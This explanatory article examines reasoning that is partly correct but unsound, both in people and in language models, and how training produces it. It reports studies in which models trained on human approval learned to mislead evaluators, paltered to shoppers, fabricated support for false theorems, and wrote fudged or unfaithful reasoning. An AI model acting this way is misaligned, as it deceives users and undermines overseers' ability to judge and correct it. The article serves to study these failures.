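# Partly correct but unsound reasoning by AI systems and its risks to users and overseers

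## What makes reasoning partly correct and still unsound

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, give reasons along with their answers, and often most of those reasons are true. A model may state ten facts correctly and draw nine good inferences from them and one bad one, and its answer may depend on the bad one. Reasoning is partly correct but unsound when most of its statements are true or most of its steps are good, but they still fail to support the conclusion. Plainly wrong output, by contrast, contains an error that the intended reader would notice at once without checking the reasoning, such as a date of death in a biography that is earlier than the date of birth.

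Both users and overseers have to deal with such reasoning. Users act on an AI system's replies, as when a patient decides whether to take a test or a programmer pastes in a fix. Researchers call it over-reliance when a user follows a wrong reply. Overseers, who can be people or other models, judge a system's output in order to approve it, correct it or train the model that wrote it.

Much of what users and overseers read is chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before or with its answer. Overseers' verdicts are then used to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Since people cannot read everything, developers also use model judges, which are language models that grade or approve another model's output. Model judges have documented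 biases, and Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) mention three in *APIFlow-Bench*: sensitivity to the order of the answers, sensitivity to their length, and a preference for the judge's own writing. A step-level checker is a program or model that scores each step of a solution as well as the final answer.

### Validity and soundness

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the usual definitions. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises (the statements it starts from) to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true, so a sound argument always has a true conclusion. A valid argument can still have false premises and a false conclusion. For example, it is valid to argue that all toasters are time-travel devices because all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel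 device.

Suppose a cancer causes symptoms at 67, when doctors diagnose it, and kills every patient at 70. Nobody lives five years past diagnosis, so five-year survival is 0%. A new screening test then finds the same cancers at 60. Every patient still dies at 70, but that is now ten years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 100%. Someone argues that screening saves lives because five-year survival rose. The premise is true but the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid and therefore unsound. Survival rose only because the test moved diagnosis earlier, an effect that epidemiologists call lead-time bias.

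The example appears in a 2012 survey by Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, and the US National Cancer Institute uses it to explain screening statistics. The mistake is easy to make, even for doctors who order such tests as part of their job. *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* reports that 76% of 412 American primary care physicians said that better survival among patients whose cancers were found by screening proves that screening saves lives. 81% said the same of lower mortality in a randomized trial, which is evidence that it does. Given figures for two hypothetical tests, 69% would "definitely recommend" the one with improved survival, and 23% the one with reduced mortality. The physicians were answering a questionnaire, however, and might decide differently with patients.

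Strict validity is too high a standard for most reasoning outside mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the standard example: seeing a thousand white swans does not guarantee that all swans are white, though it may make that likely. That argument is invalid, and so is a lot of good science. A fairer standard is whether the premises make the conclusion much more probable. The survival argument fails this standard too. Five-year survival rises whenever a test leads to earlier diagnosis, even if the test saves nobody, so the rise does not make it much more probable that the test saves lives.

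### Five forms of flaw

Small changes to the screening argument produce the different ways in which reasoning can go wrong while most of it stays right.

Reasoning can be logically valid and still unsound because it starts from a *false premise*. For example, if any rise in five-year survival means an equal fall in cancer mortality, and survival rose by 31 percentage points, then mortality fell by 31 points. Many of the physicians seem to have reasoned this way. When Wegwarth and colleagues told them that survival had risen from 68% to 99%, nearly half of those who thought the test saved lives estimated 300 to 310 fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 people screened, which is what subtraction gives. The trial figure was about 0.4 per 1,000. The premise is true in a treatment trial, where survival is one minus mortality because both are measured from the same starting point for everyone, but it is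 false in screening.

Language models do the same thing in fields where far fewer readers know enough to object. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) draws on First Proof, a set of ten questions that mathematicians took from their own research. One question asks whether a certain probability measure and a shifted copy of it are equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is no. A model began by asserting, without proof or citation, that the measure is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one, and called this a fundamental result. It then deduced that the answer was yes. The deduction was valid, but it relied on the very point the question tests, and the model's assertion about that point is false in three dimensions.

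An *invalid step* can make reasoning unsound even when every premise is true. Consider the argument "If a screening test saves lives, five-year survival rises. Survival rose. So the test saves lives." Logicians call this affirming the consequent, and it fails because survival can also rise for other reasons. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose faults in cloud software, lists this fallacy among others. It illustrates hasty generalization with a model that sees one failed login request on one machine and concludes that the whole service is down. Some invalid steps are harder to spot. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a "dropped condition", in which the rule is that if A is true, then B and C are both true. B is false and C is true, so A must be false. The invalid step considers only C, which a reader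 can confirm is true, and concludes that A is true.

An *omission* leaves out a premise or step that the conclusion needs. For example, patients used to live three years after diagnosis and now live ten, which seems to show that they live longer. That would follow if doctors still diagnosed them at the same age, but they don't, and the argument leaves this out. People constantly omit premises, mostly without harm. They can conclude that Juan has no wife because he is a bachelor, without adding that bachelors are unmarried. An omission causes trouble when the missing premise is false or nobody has checked it. In another First Proof question, about smoothing a surface with corners, the model proved that the smoothing works near every corner but never checked that the local solutions fit together where they overlap. Each local step was right, and the proof looked finished. An argument can also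 omit a qualification. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), on language models that discuss news stories with one another, notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading even when plenty of them survive.

The boundaries between these forms depend partly on how the author writes the argument. "Survival rose, therefore screening saves lives" is an invalid step as written. If we take the author to be assuming that higher survival means more lives saved, the flaw is an omission. If the author states that assumption, it is a false premise. The difference matters a good deal to readers because a stated assumption is easier to check than an omitted one.

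A report contains an *internal contradiction* if, for example, it opens by saying that screened patients still die at 70 and closes by crediting the test with seven extra years of life. These claims cannot both be true, so no argument that relies on both is sound, although classical logic still counts it as valid because its premises can never all be true together. A contradiction is the only flaw here that a reader can find without knowing any medicine, by comparing two sentences, provided the reader remembers the first on reaching the second. AI systems often fail to notice or act on such conflicts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those,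 no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough because a language model annotated the runs.

Finally, an argument can reach the *right conclusion for the wrong reasons*. Both hypothetical tests in the physician survey were based on real data on prostate cancer. The survival figures compared American patients of 1975 with those of 2006, and the mortality figures, 2 deaths per 1,000 without screening and 1.6 with it, came from a European randomized trial. Someone who inferred from the survival figures that prostate screening prevents some deaths would have agreed with the European trial, but only by luck. An American trial published at the same time found no reduction, so even that conclusion was in some doubt. A correct conclusion does not show that the argument for it is sound, just as finding a flaw in an argument does not refute its conclusion (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).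 An AI system's solution that reaches the right final answer through faulty reasoning is called a false-positive solution. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which labels the behaviours that appear in models' reasoning, calls it a "lucky guess". The underlying fault will be one of the other four, but checking only the answer cannot expose it.

### Why the share of correct statements says little

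It is tempting to grade a text by how much of it is true. One common score, FActScore, does so. As Schmidt and Dennig (2025) explain in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, it splits a text into atomic facts, the smallest statements that stand on their own, and computes the share that a reference source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported}]$$

where $A_y$ is the set of atomic facts in the text $y$. Written out in full, the screening argument has six true statements (two ages at diagnosis, two ages at death, two survival rates) and one false one, the conclusion. It scores 6/7, or 86%. Three more true sentences about cancer would lift it to 90% and leave the argument exactly as bad as before. A wrong publication date in an otherwise sound argument, on the other hand, costs points and changes nothing of importance. The score is a reasonable measure of what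 it measures, but it has no term for how the facts bear on one another. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) accordingly finds fact-by-fact methods poorly equipped against texts that splice true statements into a false story.

Long chains of reasoning make the mismatch worse. Suppose an argument has $N$ steps, each wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the rest, and that the answer is right only if every step is. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out these assumptions and the result, a success probability of $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For twenty steps, each right with probability 0.98,

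$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

On average, 98% of the steps are correct, but one chain in three contains an error. At 35 steps, the chance that a chain has no errors drops below one half.

Independence is a strong assumption, and a bound associated with the logician Ernest Adams does without it. Call the uncertainty of a statement the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

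$$U(\text{conclusion}) \le \sum_i U(\text{premise}_i)$$

In a valid argument, the chance that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false, because the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Adams and Levine state this theorem in a 1975 paper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966. The theorem also covers steps of reasoning, since one can write any step as a premise of the form "if this, then that". If each of twenty premises has a 0.02 chance of being false, those chances add up to 0.40, so the theorem guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.60.

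The gap between 0.60 and 0.67 comes from how the errors are distributed across the arguments. If 100 arguments have twenty premises each, and the average accuracy per premise is 98%, there are 40 false premises in total. In the worst case, no two occur in the same argument, so 40 arguments have exactly one false premise each and reach a false conclusion. At the other extreme, all twenty premises are false in the same two arguments, and the other 98 are free of error.

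The worst case can arise only if every premise is needed. Adams has a tighter bound that weights each premise by how much the conclusion depends on it, with less weight for premises that another premise can replace and none for premises the conclusion doesn't need. The encyclopedia's example has four premises, with uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. The conclusion needs the first premise and either one of the next two, but not the last. Adding all four uncertainties gives an upper bound of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty. The weighted sum halves the uncertainties of the two interchangeable premises and leaves out the unneeded one, which lowers the bound to 3/11.

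Real errors are not independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tracked errors step by step in models' reasoning and measured an error rate of 0.031 after a correct step and 0.089 after a mistaken one. If each step depended only on the one before, those rates would leave about 53% of twenty-step chains free of errors, only slightly more than the 51% expected from independent errors with the same average rate. The departure from independence was much larger in a benchmark by Wan and colleagues at the software company Postman. They gave 19 models chains of twenty linked subtasks, in which an agent has to fetch and change data through web services. Multiplying the success rates on single subtasks predicted that 41.4% of the chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. Part of the gap arises because the grading did not recheck every intermediate step, and part seems to arise because a model that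 succeeds at the early subtasks tends to succeed at the later ones. The figure of 0.67 is therefore best read as a baseline, and anyone who quotes it as the failure rate of a particular system needs evidence about that system.

All of this applies only to valid arguments. In an invalid argument, the uncertainty of the premises doesn't limit the uncertainty of the conclusion. In the screening example, the premise has zero uncertainty and the conclusion is false.

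### Lies, invented facts and misreported reasoning

Whether an argument is unsound does not depend on what its author intended. A liar asserts something he believes to be false and wants the listener to believe it. The physicians who took survival for proof were not lying, and neither is a student who drops a minus sign. People can also deceive with true statements, a practice psychologists call paltering. A language model's intentions are hard to establish, but a reader can find the bad step in its reasoning without knowing whether the model intended it.

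Inventing facts is a different fault from making unsupported claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) separates the two in its instructions for auditing persuasive arguments about a case file. Under those instructions, a claim is false if it adds a specific, checkable fact, such as a named witness, a document or a date, that appears nowhere in the evidence. Anything else that goes beyond the evidence is unsupported. Checking sources catches invented facts but can miss unsupported claims. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range Google model, and confirmed no fabricated citations, yet every proof relied on at least one claim that it did nothing to justify. The sample is small, and the automatic citation check was lenient enough to pass a reference with an author's initials wrong. Still, the audit shows that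 an argument can cite real sources throughout and rest on an unjustified claim.

A chain of thought can also misreport how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer, and faithfulness is independent of soundness. If a model recommends screening because the user's question hinted at that answer, but then writes a correct argument from trial data, the argument is sound and the chain is unfaithful. If a model instead relies on the survival figures and says so in its chain, the chain is faithful but the reasoning is wrong. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for faithfulness, uses flawed reasoning as a test instrument. It prompts a model to write a passage that restates the problem, proceeds mostly correctly, makes one subtle but decisive mistake and continues with full confidence.

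## How language models come to produce it

The RFEval benchmark gets its flawed passages by asking a model to write them. Models also write flawed reasoning without being asked, in large part because of how developers train them. A model first learns from a large body of text. Developers then have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. The score usually depends on whether the final answer is right or whether people like the response, and a response with unsound reasoning can score well either way.

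### Rewarding only the final answer

For mathematics and programming, a common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out a solution, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore

$$E[r] = P(\text{right answer, sound reasoning}) + P(\text{right answer, unsound reasoning})$$

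If training gives a model 1 point for each correct final answer and 0 for each wrong one, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly averages 0.6 points, even if a third of its correct solutions reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. Bad steps often lead to wrong answers, and training then makes those steps less likely. But when a solution with a bad step happens to reach the right answer, training makes the whole solution more likely, including the bad step.

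Language models produce partly correct but unsound reasoning in several ways. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when the quadratic $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. A model assumed, without justification, that the quadratic equals 1, −1 and 1 at the points 0, ½ and 1, which gives $8x^2-8x+1$ and a total of 17. The model then checked that this quadratic stays within the limits, and concluded that 17 is the maximum. That answer is correct, but the check shows only that 17 is possible, and the solution never rules out a larger total. In another case, a model wrote seven headed steps that each described a calculation without carrying it out, and then gave the correct answer, 245.

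Wang and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of solutions with flawed reasoning among those that reach the right answer. They found higher rates on harder problems. On problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters had a higher rate than a specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion, mostly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Generating up to 256 solutions and picking the best with a reward model, a second model that scores solutions, didn't help much. Accuracy measured by final answers rose, but it stayed higher than the accuracy people found when they read the solutions. The models date from 2024, and none was the newer kind that reasons at length before answering.

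Newer models still produce false positives. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found them in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates, from 14% to 48%, are higher than typical because the researchers chose all 32 test questions from those that a small model had answered correctly at least once but never with sound reasoning.

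*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary rates. The study gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and looked for the first false step in each solution. Of 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. This count could be too high or too low, because it includes false claims that did not affect the rest of the argument and leaves out plausible claims that merely lack support. It is also somewhat subjective. Physicists and a parallel review by language models disagreed about whether a solution contained an error in about a fifth of the cases both covered, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions counted as flawed.

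Mang and colleagues sorted the false positives, or correct answers reached through unsound reasoning, of a small model that they had trained with outcome rewards. In the largest group, with 34 cases, the model performed an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. In 22 cases, an invalid step happened to give the right number, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In 21 cases, the model tested a few values and declared a general rule, and in 18 it assumed something convenient, for example that a triangle is equilateral in a problem where the largest possible triangle happens to be. Another 15 cases contained slips that didn't affect the final answer, like finding $x=-5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $|x|$.

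Mang and colleagues call the remaining 21 miracle steps. The derivation wanders or breaks down, and then the correct expression appears without being derived. To find its source, they made the model answer without reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. For problems with miracle steps, the right answer was on the list 83% of the time, compared with 63% for other false positives. Chance can't explain these rates, at least for the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The researchers think the model had memorised many of the answers from its original training text. It might also be estimating some from features of the question. Either way, it can reach the answer without the derivation, and RLVR rewards it for doing so.

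None of this proves that outcome rewards cause the problem, since a model could write false positives before any such training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) has more direct evidence, from models that work with images as well as text. RLVR raised their answer accuracy, but the gain came from right answers with inconsistent reasoning, which became much more frequent. The share of answers that were right and had consistent reasoning did not change. When Mang and colleagues instead based the reward on whole solutions, scored against a rubric written for each problem, miracle steps fell by 71%. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems that the model solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

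False positives can also spread from one model to the next. Developers often make training data by having a model write many solutions and keeping the ones with the right final answer. As Wang and colleagues point out, this filter lets every false positive through, and a model that learns from them may learn the answers more than the method.

### Rewarding approval

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer that a program could use to check the response. Developers therefore use RLHF, in which the reward depends on what evaluators think of a response in the time they have. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator approves it, and what score it gets from an automatic stand-in for the evaluator. Training raises that score. If the stand-in misses the same errors people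 do, human approval will rise too, but correctness may not.

The researchers tested this with two small models. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained one version of it with a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. The other model wrote programs, and its reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Two tests is close to the number people wrote in a pilot study, where human evaluators averaged only 2.4 simple tests per program.

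People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Correctness barely changed with training, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The evaluators also got worse at their job:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
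|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Lack of effort does not seem to explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Training had changed the errors from plainly wrong output to partly correct but unsound reasoning. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent, relied on selective quotations from the passage or convincing made-up figures, and contained subtler mistakes about cause and effect. The programs had more tangled control flow, which made them harder to read, and they passed the evaluators' own tests.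 In one example, the program from after training passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier one passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and failed the evaluator's first test.

Researchers have often cited the study as evidence that ordinary RLHF does this. Another group that wanted to build on it later re-ran the code and found serious problems. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so the model's input lacked the information needed to answer most questions. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story, so they could not distinguish a true argument from a persuasive one. Each trained model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

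The group then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could take in longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. When they restored the truncation in the new set-up, accuracy fell a good deal, but reward and accuracy still didn't diverge as they had originally, so truncation did not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation or correct the other two experiments. The programming task had a milder version of the flaw, with about 30% of problem descriptions too long for the limit.

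The original researchers stand by their claim, replying that truncation is common in training software and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates evaluators who have no time to read it. Their critics accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behaviour has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. But they dispute that this study shows how strong the incentive is in a normal RLHF set-up.

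I think the critics are right about that, since a model that can't see the story can only get better at sounding right.

The human results still hold for the models that people judged, and they show what happens when answers can't be checked against the facts, either by the model or in assigning its reward.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines a case in which the model has the facts. An AI shopping assistant sees a table of product features, while the customer sees only prices and asks about a feature. The table shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it lacks it, or omits the information. Before RLHF, a small Llama model claimed the feature for 11.8% of products that lacked it, compared with 67.9% after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

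"Bullshit" here is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. To measure it, the researchers compare what a model claims with the probability it assigns to the claim when asked a multiple-choice question. Their bullshit index is

$$BI = 1 - |r_{pb}(p, y)|$$

where $p$ is that probability, $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the claim and 0 if it denies it, and $r_{pb}$ is the correlation between the two. An honest model scores near 0 because its claims follow its beliefs. So does a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs. A model that praises products regardless scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, which suggests that the model still had the information and that its claims had come loose from it. The measure does assume that a multiple-choice probability is a fair reading of what a model believes.

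After RLHF, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Paltering, such as mentioning a fund's strong past returns but leaving out its high risk, rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios, the largest increase among the four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked. It also became more harmful. With the other three kinds held fixed, paltering lowered the value customers got from their decisions by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after, while the harm from unverified claims hardly changed. The increases were much smaller elsewhere, at 7.9% for paltering in a broader set of assistant roles and 4.1% on political questions. A model judge assigned the labels. It agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters agreed with one another very little.

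### Answering when the right response is to decline

Sometimes the correct response is "I don't know" or "this can't be proved". Ordinary scoring discourages it. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn 0, then a guess with any chance of success beats a refusal. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

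$$p - (1-p)c > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, a model should decline unless it is at least 75% likely to be right. With no penalty, it should always answer, even if it has to guess, and if it explains its answer, it will give reasons for the guess.

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided a question, while larger and more heavily trained ones much more often gave an answer that looked sensible but was wrong. Those models are now several generations old. Liang and colleagues found the same change within a single model, their shopping assistant. When the table had no information about a feature, the model expressed uncertainty 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7%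 after. It claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after.

In mathematics, the equivalent test is to ask for a proof of something false. BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark by Petrov and colleagues, does this with altered theorems. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, reports that the strongest model in the original test still "proved" about 29% of them, and that attempts to reduce the behaviour helped but did not end it. That figure is for models from 2025, and the rate for current ones may differ. A proof of a false theorem must contain a flaw, but the rest of it can be sound mathematics.

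Models sometimes limit their claims. Koren, an economist, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to design a payment scheme for a problem about grade inflation. Working alone, the model declined to claim that the scheme would balance its budget and pointed out an assumption that another result depended on. But of the three methods Koren tried, having the model work alone produced the most finished-looking text and the least checking. He tested a single problem and presents the work only as a proof of concept.

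### Answer first, reasons afterwards

People often make up their minds and then look for reasons. Something similar can happen in a language model, even though the chain of thought comes before the answer on the page. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test for it by cutting the chain short. They stop it after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it gave with the full chain. The causal importance of the reasoning is then

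$$CIR = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k, p_T)$$

where $JS$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the answer is already as likely after the first few words as at the end, the score is near 0, and the rest of the chain made little difference.

The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. The chain's causal importance fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the chain alone, with the answer removed. On 17 kinds of puzzle, this became harder after training. In tasks that involve rearranging a matrix, for instance, accuracy could improve while the chain shrank to an outline of the operations, with no intermediate results to check.

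This matters for soundness because training doesn't penalize a mistake in the chain that doesn't affect the answer. The result has limits, though. On puzzles where the chain scored low on both measures, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so those puzzles didn't need written reasoning. Where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the chain reliably became more important. A small amount of training on good worked solutions before RLVR also largely fixed the problem. A large model doing a long calculation probably depends on its chain much more than this small model did on easy puzzles.

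*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) shows more clearly what reasoning looks like when the answer comes first. The study gives models a student's wrong answer and asks for the reasoning that might have led to it. In one case the model correctly worked out 18 and then changed the calculation to get the required 36. In another it found 10 and then subtracted 6 without justification to get 4. The study calls this "correct-then-fudge". Nearly every step is right, and the one bad step is there to reach the required answer. Because the researchers supplied the answers, these examples don't show how often models do this unprompted. But a remembered answer can have the same effect, as the miracle steps suggest, and so can a hint from the user.

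Hints also make unsound reasoning harder to detect. MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark cited by Yeadon and colleagues, found that a model's reasoning is harder to monitor when a planted answer mainly affects the final response than when an added condition shapes the intermediate steps.

### Failures in research-level proofs

In research mathematics, a correct answer alone is rarely enough, because someone has to read the proof. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions in *First Proof*, kept the answers encrypted for a short time, and later added their solutions and comments. This first round was an informal experiment, and according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers did not grade submitted solutions. But the mathematicians commented in detail on what models got wrong, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee identified four types of failure from those comments.

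One way to avoid declining a question is to rely on an unproved premise, such as the one about equivalent measures. Another is to assume that local smoothings fit together without checking. A third is to invent citations. On a question in algebraic topology, several attempts cited lemmas that do not exist, and at least one seems to have cited a made-up paper. The fourth is to solve a different problem, with real mathematics, without saying so. One question asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, and it ruled out processes that use the distribution to set their own transition rates. The model offered a standard construction that does this. In other attempts it replaced the polynomials in the question with better-known relatives.

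Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those the mathematicians had tested, and found none correct. In four, the model introduced an unjustified claim with a phrase like "standard argument" or "fundamental result", so a reader could at least see where to check. In the other four, it applied a real theorem or formula in a setting where it doesn't hold, with no such phrase. Eight proofs are too few to establish how often each kind of error occurs.

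The second batch, which ran from March to June 2026, did have formal grading by expert referees. Four systems submitted 39 proofs for ten new problems, and at least two referees reported on each proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that for seven of the problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. This result combines all four systems, so no single system necessarily managed all seven. Nine of the paper's authors developed or led one of the systems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) gives the grades for its own system: six proofs correct up to minor revisions, one with partial progress that needed major revisions, two rejected, and no submission for the tenth problem because of technical errors. Three of its nine proofs therefore did not hold up as written, and it took expert referees to identify them.

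## Which flaws readers notice and which they miss

The referees who found the faulty proofs in First Proof's second batch knew the field and were looking for mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical test or a news story usually knows less, has less time, and often has a view on the answer before reading the argument. That view affects which flaws the reader reports.

### Belief bias

People tend to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion seems true, which psychologists call belief bias. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* illustrates it with two arguments of the same form, which run roughly as follows:

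- Nothing addictive is cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive.

Both arguments are invalid. In a world where cheap cigarettes exist but expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things, the premises of the cigarette argument are true, since nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. Its conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, is false. People often accept this argument because they already believe its conclusion, but they usually reject the other argument, which has the same form.

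Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, ran three experiments on arguments like these. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), a short blog account of the work, gives the share of people who accepted each type:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

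When people believed the conclusion, validity made no difference to whether they accepted the argument. When they didn't, they could tell valid arguments from invalid ones and accepted the valid ones far more often. These rates probably overstate the bias. On average, believability changes acceptance by 65 points in the table and validity by only 19, but Evans and colleagues describe the effects of belief and logic as equally substantial in their abstract. The table most likely comes from the experiment in which belief mattered most.

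Psychologists disagree about what causes belief bias. On the selective scrutiny account, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues explain in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* that, on the misinterpreted necessity account, people do check the logic but misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. When the premises allow the conclusion without forcing it, people let belief decide. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes a further account, in which people picture one situation that fits the premises and accept a conclusion that holds in it. They look for a counterexample, such as the world with addictive, expensive cigarettes, only if the conclusion is unbelievable.

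The accounts suggest different remedies. Readers who never check an argument need a reason to do so, while those who check but mistake "could be true" for "must be true" need to learn the difference. Belief bias is sometimes reasonable. Even a neat argument probably contains a flaw if you have good reason to reject its conclusion, so it makes sense to examine it more closely. The problem is that readers accept arguments without scrutiny when they agree with the conclusion. Model judges may share this bias, since *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that an argument's content also affects how models reason.

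### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

Chains of thought are longer and looser than syllogisms, which state all their premises. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people find particular flaws in chains of thought. The participants were 800 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each saw one picture of an everyday situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

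GPT-4 wrote reasoning chains without flaws, which the researchers checked by hand. To plant a flaw, they had a model find the sentences that mattered most to the verdict. For an omission, they deleted one of these sentences and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote one to deny its main claim, so that it conflicted with the rest of the chain. For an invented detail, they added something plausible that appeared in neither the picture nor the text. Suppose the verdict is that a man was wrong to leave a shop with a coat he hadn't paid for. The researchers would delete the sentence about not paying to create an omission, or change it to say that he paid to create a contradiction. For an invented detail, they might add a guard shouting behind him.

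The verdict varied independently of the reasoning. In half of the cases it matched the source dataset's label, and in the rest it differed from it. The label records what most human annotators thought. Four kinds of chain and two kinds of verdict made eight groups of about 100 people each, so about 600 people read a flawed chain and about 200 read a clean one.

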